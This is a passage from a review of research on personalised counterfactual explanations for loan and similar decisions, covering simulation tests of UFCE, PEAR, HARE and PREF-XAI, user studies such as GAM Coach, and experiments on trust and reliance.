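The table is more informative about the drawbacks of limits. At the tightest cap, giving DiCE the limits reduced its plausible results from 40 of the 50 cases to 15. UFCE found a feasible one-feature change in only 16% of cases, so most applicants with limits this tight would have to change several things, and 40% would get no plan even from the three-feature version. The extra searching adds little time. The three-feature version took 1.10 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.61 for DiCE with limits and 0.28 for the one-feature version.

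Unlike most applicants, these simulated users offer to change every feature, and they let numerical features rise but never fall. In the loan example, such a user could offer to borrow more but not less. They also have the same relative freedom on every feature, whereas a real applicant may be able to save a great deal but not earn more.

A second experiment chose the caps at random instead of giving every feature an equal allowance. Over ten runs, UFCE's three-feature version averaged 88.2% and DiCE with limits averaged 39.2%. Both are close to their results at the 60% cap, so UFCE's lead doesn't depend on equal allowances. The lead does vary with the dataset. Suffian and colleagues tried five datasets with caps at 50% of the median absolute deviation. On wine quality, the three-feature version averaged 42 feasible results per test set and DiCE averaged 25, but on Oscar nominations the averages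 were only 18 and 17. A later study, *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, tested UFCE with people.

### When people can change only a few features

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* examines a stricter limit, in which users rule out whole features. Its main dataset contains artificial loan applications with four changeable features: income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. The researchers randomly chose which of the four each simulated user could change.

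The tests compared two ways of finding a plan. One searches a grid of possible changes for each applicant and rejects any plan that would make the application less typical of the data. The other is a neural network trained to produce plans directly, with plausibility as one of several goals.

| Features the user can change | Grid search: users with a successful plan | Network: users with a successful plan | Network: users with a plausible result |
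|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

Limits hurt both methods. When users could change only two features, the grid search found no plan for nearly half of them. The network found a plan for almost everyone, but about half of its plans were implausible. Applicants may not notice that a plan is unrealistic, whereas they can see when a system has found nothing. The network's advantage is speed. With three or four changeable features, it produced plans for everyone in about ten minutes, while the grid search took more than two hours.

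The average cost of a plan hardly rose as the limits tightened. With the grid search, it went from 0.057 with four features to 0.077 with one. But the average covers only successful plans, and 78% of users had none when limited to one feature. A developer who looked only at average cost would miss the main effect of the limits, which was to leave more users without a successful plan.

Soft preferences did less damage, because they leave every feature available. But for the same reason, they didn't always keep a user's least preferred feature out of the plan.

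Simulated users are good enough for measuring these trade-offs, because the software returns the same plans for the same limits, whoever sets them. They can't show how common each kind of limit is among real applicants. The problem is modest if most refused applicants can change three features, but severe if most can change only one. According to the paper, sampled preferences can't replace feedback from real users.

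### Learning from simulated answers

Testing methods that learn preferences requires more elaborate simulated users, with preferences they can answer questions about. PEAR learns how hard each change is for a person by asking them to choose between plans. De Toni and colleagues tested it on an income dataset (Adult) and a credit dataset (GiveMeSomeCredit). They gave each simulated user random weights in the same formula for difficulty that PEAR uses. One type of user always picked the easiest plan, while the other sometimes made mistakes, following the same probability rule that PEAR assumes.

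They measured progress on a scale where 1 is the cost of the plan PEAR would suggest without asking anything, and 0 is the cost of the plan it would suggest if it knew the user's true weights. After ten questions, the results were:

| Simulated user | Income data | Credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses from four plans, no mistakes | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Chooses from two plans, some mistakes | 0.40 | 0.45 |

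Ten answers therefore closed 55% to 91% of the gap. This is the best evidence that the questions themselves help, because the same search produced the plans before and after the answers. But the gap is measured against the best plan PEAR found, and a better search might find an easier one.

The paper's headline claim that PEAR's plans cost up to 50% less is based on a comparison with methods that don't ask users any questions. With users who made some mistakes, PEAR's plans cost 49% less on the income data and 38% less on the credit data than plans from FARE, an earlier method by three of the same researchers. For applicants who had especially low scores from the model, the savings were 31% and 18%. Elsewhere the paper describes the plans as "at least 50% cheaper", which these figures don't support.

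The saving also depends on which method PEAR is compared with. CSCF, another method that asks users no questions, produced plans that cost only 5% more than PEAR's on the income data and about the same on the credit data. But it found plans for only 78% of users on the income data and 57% on the credit data, compared with 100% and 89% for PEAR, and the users it failed may well have been the harder cases.

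HARE, which asks people to compare whole counterfactuals, has no cost formula, so Kancheti and colleagues simulated each person's wishes as a single ideal counterfactual. They picked it at random from the points where the model only just approves. Given two counterfactuals, the simulated user chose the one closer to the ideal. The tests covered 150 people in each of three datasets, on income, reoffending and credit. Six existing methods supplied the first counterfactual, and each simulated user answered up to 30 questions.

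HARE improved on all six methods. With the method of Wachter and colleagues as the starting point, a neural network as the model and an ideal plan far from the person's own data, the distance to the ideal changed as follows:

| | Income | Reoffending | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting method alone | 0.93 | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| HARE, ignoring the answers and choosing at random | 1.01 | 0.39 | 1.21 |
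| HARE, 30 questions in one round | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| HARE, 30 questions over five rounds | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

The random version generated the same kinds of variants but did no better than the starting method, so HARE's improvement came from the answers. HARE learned the direction of the ideal changes better than their size. On a scale where 0 means a plan changes the features in the same proportions as the ideal and 1 means the two point in unrelated directions, its score on the income data fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Ten questions in a single round brought the distance on that dataset to 0.69, the same as 30 did, although the credit data benefited from more.

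The plans got worse by the usual measure of proximity. On the income data, their average distance from the person's own data rose from 0.02 to 0.25. Personalisation should increase this distance when someone's ideal plan is far from where they started.

Greco and colleagues tested PREF-XAI, their method for ranking if-then rules, on datasets about customers leaving a bank, customers leaving a telecoms company, and home-equity credit. Each simulated user's preferences followed the same additive formula that the method fits, with random weights, and each user ranked a random sample of rules without mistakes. The method's top five rules overlapped strongly with the user's true top five. Results improved as users ranked more rules, up to about 12 to 14.

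Greco and colleagues also count how many unranked rules the method placed above the user's favourite from the sample. The average was 1.3 to 4.6, depending on the dataset, when the software averaged the possible weights, and 1.7 to 5.4 when it used the weights with the largest margin. They present these rules as discoveries, but they count them whether or not the simulated user would agree with the placement. The largest-margin weights produced more discoveries but generally matched the user's true ranking slightly less well, so some of the extra discoveries may be errors.

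The paper also reports a rank correlation that looks wrong. In its worked example, it gives a correlation of 0.41 between the inferred and true rankings, where 1 means identical. The printed rankings disagree on only three of 105 pairs, which gives 0.94. If the same calculation produced the correlations in the main experiments, those may be wrong too.

### Simulated users that fit the method

In all three tests, the simulated users behave much as the method assumes. The costs of PEAR's users follow PEAR's formula, and PREF-XAI's users score rules with PREF-XAI's formula. HARE assumes less, but it is tested only on users whose ideal plans lie on the approval threshold, with no safety margin. HARE moves every plan it shows to that same threshold.

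Tests like this can show that a method does badly because it gets too few answers, because the answers contain mistakes, or because its search is poor, but they can't show whether it would do badly with real users if people don't think in weighted sums.

Simulated users whose preferences come from PEAR's formula can't expose failures caused by a cap on how much something can change, because the formula has no way to represent one. In the loan example, suppose the applicant can easily get a raise of $4,000, but their employer's pay scale rules out anything more. PEAR offers a choice between earning $10,000 more and borrowing $5,000 less, and the applicant picks the smaller loan because a $10,000 raise is impossible. Unable to represent the cap, PEAR infers that income is hard to change and recommends borrowing $5,000 less. The applicant would have preferred to earn $4,000 more and borrow only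 $3,000 less.

De Toni and colleagues did test one kind of mismatch between PEAR's formula and users' true costs. They removed all the links between features from the formula, such as a degree making a raise easier to get, but kept them in the true costs. The cost of PEAR's plans rose by about 18% on the income data and 6% on the credit data. This is encouraging, but the users' true costs were still weighted sums.

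Random preferences can also be unlike any that a real person would hold. Kancheti and colleagues describe a simulated 54-year-old who works 35 hours a week and whose ideal plan is to work two hours, make $17,184 in capital gains and lose $4,248 on other investments. HARE suggested 20.5 hours, a gain of $12,537 and a loss of $1,021, which the researchers call more reasonable for this user. This plan is closer to the random target, but few people would want to lose $1,021.

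The simulated users also have set preferences from the start, so the tests leave out the process of discovering them, which HARE is meant to help with. The tests don't account for people who get bored by the twentieth question, forget to mention a medical bill or mistake a preference for a firm limit. Nobody carries out the plans either. PEAR's 49% saving is measured by its own formula, and a real applicant might save a lot of time and effort, save a little or need more.

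### Making simulations more realistic

Researchers can check a simulation against people before relying on it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) did this with programs trained to make predictions from explanations, in tasks such as finding faults in data. For each of two tasks, the researchers split 80 people into four groups, which differed in the explanation they received. The programs did relatively well with the explanations that helped people and worse with those that didn't. The tests of UFCE, PEAR, HARE and PREF-XAI included no such comparison.

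Language models may make more lifelike participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) replaced the people in an earlier study, which compared counterfactual and causal explanations, with seven language models. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, although agreement varied between models and with settings such as whether the model remembered its earlier answers. This approach could help researchers screen designs cheaply. It is less useful for studying personal limits, because a language model can invent a plausible pay scale but can't show how many refused applicants are on one.

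Researchers can also estimate preferences from what people do. *Follow the Herd* (2026) treats the changes that people in a given position most often make as the easiest ones. This replaces invented assumptions about difficulty with observed behaviour, but it still describes the typical person. A change may also be common for reasons other than ease, as when many people move to a cheaper flat because their rent went up.

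*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) suggests that once a system is in use, developers correct its estimates of how hard each change is for users. If the software rates further education as easy but users keep choosing to change jobs instead, the developer can rate education as harder. De Toni and colleagues doubt that past data can reveal an individual's preferences, because most people apply for a loan only a few times in their lives. Records of many users' choices could still give developers a better starting point for the questions and more realistic simulated users for the next test.

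## What people ask for when they rate explanations or set their own limits

Researchers choose the preferences of simulated users, so to find out what real people prefer, they have to show people explanations and record their choices, or give people controls and record what they set. Most of these studies use loan applications, but their participants had not actually been refused the loan. They ranked plans for strangers, imagined themselves as applicants or played a character.

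### Whether people prefer the smallest change

The standard formulas assume that the plan that changes least is best. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima tested this assumption on people in 2024. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, report that participants in the 2024 study gave poor ratings to plans optimised for proximity and sparsity, and described them as unrealistic or undesirable. Participants' willingness to accept a plan also did not reliably follow its computed cost. Liedeker and colleagues similarly found weak correlations between ratings and computed measures.

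Choudhury's group ran a pilot with 20 people recruited online. Each participant saw 20 refused loan applications and picked the more acceptable of two plans for reversing each refusal. The plans could change income, credit score, type of employment, level of education and loan amount. Participants chose the plan with better proximity 63.81% of the time and the sparser plan 69.51% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so both measures help predict which plan people prefer, but neither predicts it well.

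The proximity figure probably understates how often the measure predicts people's choices, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which two versions of proximity disagreed. The plain version adds up each change as a share of the feature's range, while the weighted version also multiplies each change by a difficulty that the researchers chose. In the loan example, earning $10,000 more and borrowing $5,000 less would qualify as a pair, because the smaller loan becomes the nearer plan if income counts double. Earning $10,000 more and earning $20,000 more would not qualify, even though proximity would predict nearly everyone's choice between them.

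In the pilot, the two versions always disagreed, and participants followed the researchers' weights only 36% of the time, so these guesses about what is hard to change were worse than no weights at all. One participant would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government job than borrowed less.

People may not look for the smallest change when changes carry no penalty. In the digit experiment by Delaney and colleagues, computer science students made significantly larger edits than three of the four algorithms, including the standard method from Wachter's group. The fourth, Revise, builds its images with a model of the training data and made edits at least as large as the students'. Even the students told to change as little as possible made larger edits than the minimal ones the algorithms found.

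The students added parts that made an object recognisable. In the pilot with doodles, they added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had misclassified as a mushroom. The network's average confidence in the correct label was 0.94 for the digits that people had edited and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms' versions. For each digit, the researchers compared the algorithms' images with the average of all 42 people's edits. Averaging cannot make edits look larger than they were, so it does not explain why people's edits were larger, though it may have made the human versions look more typical of their class.

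This doesn't mean that loan applicants want bigger changes. The students were trying to help the network get the label right, so it made sense to change more than necessary. Adding a pen stroke also takes almost no effort, while earning an extra $5,000 takes work. People probably value small changes because changes are hard to make. If so, how hard a change is for the particular person matters more than the distance.

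Participants who consider loans favour modest plans. In Wang and colleagues' study of GAM Coach, the web tool for setting limits on recourse, 41 people posed as refused applicants and chose plans that changed an average of 2.11 features. They often explained that a plan was simple or that they could live with the compromise. No chosen plan changed the number of past bankruptcies or the length of employment. Some participants chose a plan because it would benefit them apart from the loan. One wanted to use less of their available credit because they thought it was wise anyway. A distance formula cannot represent this reason because it penalises every change, including those the person would welcome.

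### How far preferences differ between people

Participants in Choudhury's pilot did not broadly agree on what is hard to change. Two who ranked the five features by their willingness to change them put the loan amount at opposite ends. If people broadly agreed, developers could correct the standard formulas with a single set of weights.

The main study then tested whether weights fitted to one person would predict that person's choices. Choudhury and colleagues recruited participants through a university's mailing lists, personal contacts and social media, and 41 people completed two video interviews of about an hour each. In the first, each person chose between two plans in 25 scenarios. The researchers fitted the answers with a Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into a strength score for each item. A feature that the person readily agreed to change got a high score and therefore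 a low weight. In the second interview, each person chose between two plans in 15 new scenarios, where one plan was better by the person's own weights and the other was better by unweighted proximity.

| Weights behind the rival plan | Participants | How often they chose it over the plan with better plain proximity |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own guesses | 20 online workers | 36% |
| One set for everyone, based on the pilot | 41 interviewees | 40–60% for most people |
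| Each person's own | The same 41 interviewees | 80% on average |

Even weights based on other people's answers predicted most participants' choices about as well as a coin toss. Personal weights did far better, matching the choices of 31 of the 41 participants in at least 70% of scenarios. Only two participants' choices matched plain proximity more often than not. This is good evidence that preferences vary, and that a system can learn them from one set of answers and use them to predict another. However, the scenarios involved only five features from an artificial dataset, and 25 questions is a lot to ask of an applicant.

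Participants in the GAM Coach study disagreed in a similar way about how hard it was to change the loan amount. Nineteen of the plans they chose reflected a difficulty setting for the loan amount, which was "very easy" in six plans and "impossible" in nine.

The role-play may have caused some of this disagreement. Participants picked one of 500 refused applicants to impersonate and had to imagine much of that person's life. Someone who imagined an urgent hospital bill would call the loan amount impossible to change, while someone who imagined a holiday would call it very easy. Real applicants also borrow for different reasons, so their preferences must vary too, but the split of six against nine does not measure by how much.

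Afrabandpey and Spranger found less benefit from personal input. Their method takes general rules from experts and difficulty values from users, and they tested the two kinds of input separately. In both tests, each participant ranked ten counterfactuals for each of five people from a dataset.

The test of the general rules took half of each set from plain DiCE and half from a version that followed three rules about age and education. Four data scientists had agreed on these rules. All 18 participants gave better average ranks to the version with the rules, and 64% of their first choices came from it.

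To test personal input, the researchers had 16 participants rate how hard each feature was to change, from 1 to 5. Half of the counterfactuals in each set then used these ratings as well as the experts' rules, and the other half used only the rules. Ten of the 16 participants gave better average ranks to the counterfactuals that used their ratings, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

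The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Sixteen people are too few to reveal a modest one, and the two versions often produced identical counterfactuals, possibly because, as in the loan example, a multiplier has no effect until it is large enough to change which plan ranks first. Each participant also gave only one set of ratings, which the software applied to five strangers.

The result for the general rules is useful because many of the problems that make a counterfactual unacceptable are problems for every user, such as requiring a person to get younger. Developers can fix these without asking users for feedback.

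### Firm limits and degrees of difficulty

Weights describe how much harder one change is than another. Choudhury and colleagues also looked for points beyond which a person would refuse a change. In the second interview, they asked each participant to choose between two plans, such as raising their income from $5,000 to $5,500 or cutting the loan from $10,000 to $9,000. If the participant chose the raise, the interviewer increased it to $6,000, then $6,500, and so on, until the participant switched to the smaller loan or rejected both plans. If they switched, the interviewer then cut the loan further in the same way.

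Every participant had a limit for every feature, but the procedure almost guaranteed this result because the interviewer kept raising the demand until the person refused. The participants' reasons are more informative. One would not accept a plan that needed a credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of on-time payments. Another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Barocas and colleagues argued that a lender's data would not contain this kind of fact about a person's circumstances.

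Limits also seem to have determined most of the choices. The researchers classified both plans as acceptable to the participant in only 32 of 369 scenarios. In the other 91%, at most one plan was acceptable, so weights could not have affected the choice. The personal weights may therefore have predicted choices partly because they reflected limits, since a feature that someone cannot change looks like one that is very hard to change.

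Choudhury and colleagues combine limits and weights in a two-stage model of how people choose. A person first discards any plan that breaks one of their limits, then takes the remaining plan with the lowest weighted distance. The researchers report that the model predicts choices with 84.4% accuracy, but this figure covers only the 32 scenarios in which both plans were acceptable. The model predicted 27 of those correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 68% to 93%. The researchers also acknowledge that they built the model from the same data, so the figure may be too high. The order of the stages is more useful than the accuracy figure because it implies that a system should ask about limits before preferences. The researchers note that people can state their limits directly, so the system doesn't have to infer them.

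When two plans differed only in whether they gave an exact figure or a rounded one, such as $5,766.01 or $5,800, participants chose each about half the time.

*Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024) compares how users experience setting locks and ranges with how they experience setting difficulty weights. Participants played a refused loan applicant and could enter all three in a web form connected to DiCE, which returned up to three plans at a time. They preferred the locks and ranges, and found them less demanding, because these were easier to understand and gave them more control over the result.

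This preference fits the way the search works. Locks have predictable effects, but a user who sees only the resulting plans cannot easily tell what a given multiplier will do. The participants also used the settings to explore what other plans were possible, but did not always find additional settings useful or necessary.

People will still use difficulty ratings if the ratings are simple. Of the 63 plans participants chose in the GAM Coach study, 49 reflected at least one difficulty setting and 44 reflected at least one range. But GAM Coach's difficulty scale includes "impossible", which in effect locks a feature, so some of the 49 plans reflected a lock. By default, a plan could change up to four features. Seven participants lowered that limit to one, and five lowered it to two.

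### What people do with the controls

The GAM Coach study is the most detailed record of people setting their own limits. Wang and colleagues recruited 50 people online and showed them a three-minute video about the tool. They analysed the 41 who answered at least four of eight quiz questions correctly. These participants used the tool freely until they found at least one plan that would satisfy them if they were the refused applicant. The first five plans used default settings, and later batches used the settings the participant had entered. The software logged every action.

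Thirty-three people settled on a plan that followed their own settings, and eight chose a default plan. The median participant went through three batches, or about 15 plans. Finding a satisfactory plan took an average of 8 minutes and 38 seconds.

The study had no control group, which makes the split between 33 and eight hard to interpret. People who kept looking saw more and more personalised plans. If all 41 people had picked at random from five default and ten personalised plans, about 27 would have chosen a personalised one. Some participants also continued out of curiosity, including one who passed over the first plans just to see more. A comparison group that received fresh default plans in each round would have separated the effect of the settings from the effect of seeing more plans. The random version of HARE served this purpose in the tests with simulated users.

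The logs are better evidence of how people arrive at their limits. Of the participants who set a range for a feature, 88% immediately changed it again. Of those who set a difficulty, 28% did the same, mostly by moving from "easy" to "very easy" or from "hard" to "very hard". Wang and colleagues think people needed practice to learn what the settings did. The slider's design may also explain part of the gap, because setting a range involves dragging two ends, while setting a difficulty takes one click. Either way, if a bank treated an applicant's first entry as final, it would often be using a number the applicant was about to change.

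Before setting any limits or difficulties, 32 of the 41 participants tried hypothetical values, such as a different credit score, to see how the model's score changed, although the task did not require it. They did this 99 times in total, counting each feature once per person, and only 39 of those cases involved a feature in the plan they had been shown. They later set a limit or difficulty for about half of the features they had tested, compared with 14% of the rest. Testing may have helped them decide what to set, or they may already have been more interested in those features.

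This freedom also exposed faults in the model. Seven participants reported strange plans. One received a plan to ask for an extra $13, and another found that the model would approve a loan for a wedding but not for home improvements. They were answering a survey question specifically about such problems, so fewer people might have mentioned them unprompted.

Participants rated the tool about 5 out of 7 for ease of use, ease of understanding and enjoyment, but some struggled with the content. One read the tool's definition of credit utilisation, the share of available credit that a person is using, and was still unsure what it meant. Someone who doesn't understand the term cannot say how hard it would be to change their credit utilisation. Wang and colleagues expect that real applicants with less experience of finance or the web could find the tool overwhelming.

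Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, tested whether guidance would help. They built an interface that used the same approach as PEAR and presented one plan at a time. Users rated the plan, said how achievable each change was and could set a range for the features it changed, but could not comment on other features. The researchers compared this with an interface modelled on GAM Coach, which offered more plans and let users adjust every feature the researchers had marked as changeable. Twelve people, recruited mainly from among university students, used both interfaces, playing a different fictional applicant each time.

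Participants' ratings of the two interfaces did not differ significantly on any of the six qualities measured, such as efficiency and attractiveness. With 12 people, the study could have detected only a very large difference. The paper also draws conclusions from correlations between ratings and time spent, but it reports one as 2.6, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

The participants' comments are more useful than the scores. Several found the exploratory interface more exciting because it gave them more plans and more control. One liked expressing preferences in more detail but found that it took too long and was confusing. Participants valued the freedom to propose their own changes, but none of them made much use of it, so asking people whether they want a control is a poor way to find out whether they will use it. In the GAM Coach study, by contrast, most people experimented with the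 model.

### When people prefer the less useful explanation

A preference for an explanation is also weak evidence that it helps. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) had people act as career counsellors for students who had been rejected for an internship. A model had made the hiring decisions using only each student's ratings, from zero to five stars, in four skills. Participants could recommend up to four courses over three semesters, and each course would add one star. They had to try to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out.

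The participant saw either a counterfactual or reason codes as an explanation for the refusal. The counterfactual gave a set of star ratings that would have succeeded. The reason codes listed the three most important skills in order, much like the principal reasons that US lenders give. Neither explanation accounted for the timetable, which determined when each course was available. The courses in the counterfactual took two semesters, the shortest time possible, if the timetable was convenient. If it was inconvenient, they took three, although a different successful combination took only two.

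The second experiment replaced the single counterfactual with a bar chart of feature attributions, and the third showed two counterfactuals side by side. The researchers analysed results from 100 people in each of the first two experiments and 102 in the third. The table lists the figure for reason codes second in each pair and averages the number of semesters over successful plans.

| Explanation compared with reason codes | Participants who preferred it | Students accepted | Semesters with the inconvenient timetable |
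|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 74% | 78.5% v 77.2% | 2.90 v 2.47 |
| Feature attributions | 76% | 81.0% v 79.2% | 2.62 v 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 75% | 88.1% v 72.3% | 2.95 v 2.36 |

In each comparison, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes, but it led to slower plans when the timetable was inconvenient. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so the average of 2.90 for plans based on a single counterfactual means that roughly nine in ten took three semesters, compared with about half of those based on reason codes.

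The participants' accounts explain the difference. Most of those who saw a counterfactual recommended exactly the courses it implied. Those who saw reason codes mentioned time more often, and many turned to the next skill on the list if courses in the most important one started late. People who preferred counterfactuals liked having exact numbers, which seem to have discouraged them from looking for another route.

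Counterfactuals did well when they happened to suit the student's circumstances. With the convenient timetable, one counterfactual led to slightly faster plans than reason codes did (2.00 semesters against 2.08). Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by 16 percentage points, and also led to faster plans when the student could complete one of them within two semesters (2.13 semesters against 2.34). When neither suited the timetable, participants mostly followed one of them anyway. De Toni and colleagues identified this weakness in menus.

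The way the researchers asked about preferences may have favoured counterfactuals. Participants saw both explanations together with a refused student's ratings, but no timetable, so they couldn't see the circumstance that could make a counterfactual a bad guide. The stakes were also low. Participants earned five cents for a successful two-semester plan and one cent for a three-semester plan, and the rent problem belonged to an imaginary student. A real applicant who loses a semester, or takes on overtime to follow a plan, might judge the explanation differently afterwards.

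These experiments tested counterfactuals that were not adapted to the student. If participants could have ruled out the third semester, software that searched within that limit could have found the two-semester plan. The results support the argument that missing facts can make a recommendation worse, but they do not show that asking for those facts would fix it. Upadhyay and colleagues did not test a version that accepted limits, though they name GAM Coach as a promising candidate for the same kind of experiment.

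## What controlled experiments show about understanding, performance and reliance

To find out whether being able to shape an explanation helps people, researchers need to randomly assign some people to explanations they can shape and others to explanations they can't, then compare the results. Few experiments come close to this. Those that do measure several outcomes, and the same explanation can improve one while making another worse.

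### Trust and correct reliance

Satisfaction is a person's opinion of an explanation, and trust is their belief that the system will perform well. Researchers usually measure both with questionnaires. They may also ask people how well they understand the model, or test that understanding, for instance with questions about which features affect its output. Reliance is how often people follow the output. Correct reliance means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

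Suppose three loan officers judge the same ten applications with advice from a model that is right about seven of them.

| Officer | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Overall reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 70% |
| B | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 70% | 100% |
| C | 5 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 70% | 60% |

Officers B and C rely on the model equally often, but B makes no mistakes and C makes four. Officer A relies on it most and catches none of its errors. An explanation that leads people to follow a model more often helps them only if the extra advice they follow is right.

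Some researchers measure trust through behaviour because questionnaire answers may not match what people do. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares counterfactuals that give a single value with those that give a range. Only the ranges increased reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, and only when participants could see all the features. When the researchers hid key features, every group relied on the AI in most cases. Participants had no control over the explanations.

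Participants in the experiments below played a game, classified film reviews, made forecasts, directed a car, judged other people's loan applications or ranked shares. None of these experiments measured correct reliance by a refused applicant, which would mean following a plan that will work and that they can carry out, and rejecting one that won't.

### Feeding an alien

*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, a 2025 paper by Suffian, Kuhl, Bogliolo and Alonso-Moral, is the closest to the loan example because participants set limits for a counterfactual search. They looked after a Shub, an alien that eats leaves from five plants. Because the Shub is fictional, no player began with an advantage. On each of three planets, players chose up to six leaves of each plant to offer, without being told what made the Shub healthy. Every leaf used up part of a fixed budget.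 The Shub's growth depended on plant 2, provided the diet also contained at least three leaves each of plants 4 and 5. Plants 1 and 3 made no difference.

The researchers randomly assigned players to three groups. In two groups, software treated the player's choices as ranges and searched within them for a healthy diet. One group's software used UFCE, which searches near successful cases, and the other's used DiCE, which improves a set of counterfactuals in small steps. If the search failed, a Help button appeared and offered a suggestion. The control group got no explanations or Help button.

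The players were students at an online education company. Of the 101 who took part, 86 finished. The researchers removed 13 people who failed an attention check and three whose data the system stored incorrectly. That left 70 people: 24 in the control group, 20 with UFCE and 26 with DiCE. Ten of the 16 people removed came from the DiCE group, so the final groups may be less comparable than the original ones.

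Both explanation groups were better than the control group at naming the plants that mattered and those that didn't. The researchers found no difference between UFCE and DiCE players on this test of understanding.

Each planet was worth five points. Both explanation groups outscored the control group, and UFCE players outscored DiCE players (adjusted p = 0.022). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and the adjustment accounts for the number of groups compared.

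UFCE players may have scored higher without learning more, because the software fed the Shub the counterfactual it had computed, so a player's score depended partly on how well the software searched. UFCE also found feasible plans more often than DiCE in the tests with simulated users, which don't learn. DiCE players changed the two irrelevant plants more often, but this could reflect their own strategy or the suggestions they received.

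After the game, the researchers compared the two explanation groups' agreement with 16 statements. UFCE did significantly better on the first four statements in this table, while the differences on the other four could easily be due to chance.

| Statement, shortened | UFCE | DiCE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I learned from the suggestions how to select a good diet | 3.85 | 3.39 | 0.038 |
| I did not use the suggestions | 2.25 | 2.83 | 0.026 |
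| I am confident in the suggestions | 3.95 | 3.57 | 0.040 |
| I do not feel safe relying on the suggestions | 2.14 | 2.87 | 0.009 |
| The suggestions are useful | 4.06 | 3.66 | 0.060 |
| The suggestions are satisfying | 3.78 | 3.41 | 0.132 |
| I do not trust the suggestions | 2.25 | 2.43 | 0.796 |
| I am wary of the suggestions | 2.73 | 3.04 | 0.296 |

The researchers treat the first statement as a measure of how actionable the suggestions were, but its wording is about learning. UFCE players were more inclined to say they had learned, although they had been no better at identifying the relevant plants. They also felt more confident and safer, but did not report significantly more trust in the suggestions or less wariness of them. All three groups, including the one with no explanations, trusted the software's predictions about equally.

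With 16 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result. None of the four significant results would remain significant under the Bonferroni correction that the researchers applied to the scores, which here would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003. All four favour UFCE, which is suggestive, but they are much weaker evidence than the scores.

The paper also concludes that UFCE players relied more on the suggestions. This comes mainly from their responses to the statement "I did not use the suggestions", which reflect what they remembered doing. The game also could not have tested whether players relied on the suggestions correctly. The model behind the suggestions also determined whether the Shub got healthier, so players never received bad advice that they should have rejected.

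### The missing comparison

In the alien game, everyone who got an explanation also set the ranges for it, while the control group had no help. The explanation groups may have done better because any explanation helps, because theirs fitted the ranges they had set, because setting ranges made them think, or because they felt in control. The trial can't show which of these was the cause. Comparing UFCE with DiCE can't show this either, since both accepted ranges.

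The players also knew nothing that the software didn't, although such knowledge is the main reason for asking people about their limits. Their ranges were guesses about what the answer might be.

The trial was also small. The researchers calculated a 65% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect based on the 86 people who finished, but they analysed only 70. The standard formula gives about 50% for 86 people and about 40% for 70. Finding no significant difference in understanding is therefore weak evidence that people learn equally well from UFCE and DiCE.

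A trial that isolated the effect of having a say would need at least four groups:

| Group | States limits? | What determines the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A fixed formula |
| 2 | Yes | The same fixed formula |
| 3 | Yes | Another participant's limits |
| 4 | Yes | Their own limits |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show whether stating limits helps even if the software ignores them. No trial has made the comparison between groups 3 and 4. Both groups would do the same work and, if everyone started with the same case, see the same set of explanations. They would differ only in whether each explanation fitted the person who received it. Psychologists call this a yoked control.

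In the loan example, suppose one applicant can earn at most $4,000 more and another cannot accept a smaller loan. Plans based on their own limits would have the first earn $4,000 more and borrow $3,000 less, and the second earn $10,000 more. In group 3, they would get each other's plans, and neither could carry out the plan they got. If group 4 did no better than group 3, the benefit of asking people about their limits would have to come from being asked rather than from getting a plan that fits those limits.

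Participants in group 3 might notice that a plan ignored what they had said, so the researchers would have to tell everyone that explanations may or may not use their answers. They would also need to give participants limits that matter. These could be private timetables or budgets, like the course timetables that Upadhyay and colleagues gave students and the explanations ignored. Some plans should fail, so that the researchers can measure whether people reject them. An 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups requires about 64 people in each, or 256 across all four groups.

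Recent work has not filled this gap. *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, from October 2026, leaves a user study of its interactive counterfactuals to future work. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) compares interactive counterfactuals with static explanations in a game-like experiment. People who used the interactive version reported substantially more trust and felt they understood more. But both results were self-reported, and participants often treated an understandable decision as a fair one.

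### Using people's input to select words

Two experiments in *Selective Explanations* (Lai et al., 2023) come closer to the missing comparison. Participants used a model's predictions to help them judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Software highlighted the ten words that contributed most to each prediction. The selective version greyed out any of these words that people would consider irrelevant, such as "this" or "to". The greyed words stayed visible, so participants could still see that the model had used them.

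The first experiment divided 118 people into three groups. The control group saw ordinary highlights. The other two groups first gave input on ten reviews. One group wrote down the words they considered important, and the other agreed or disagreed with each word the software had highlighted. The software learned from each person's answers to predict which words they would consider relevant in other reviews. Everyone then judged the same 20 new reviews, and the model was wrong about half of them.

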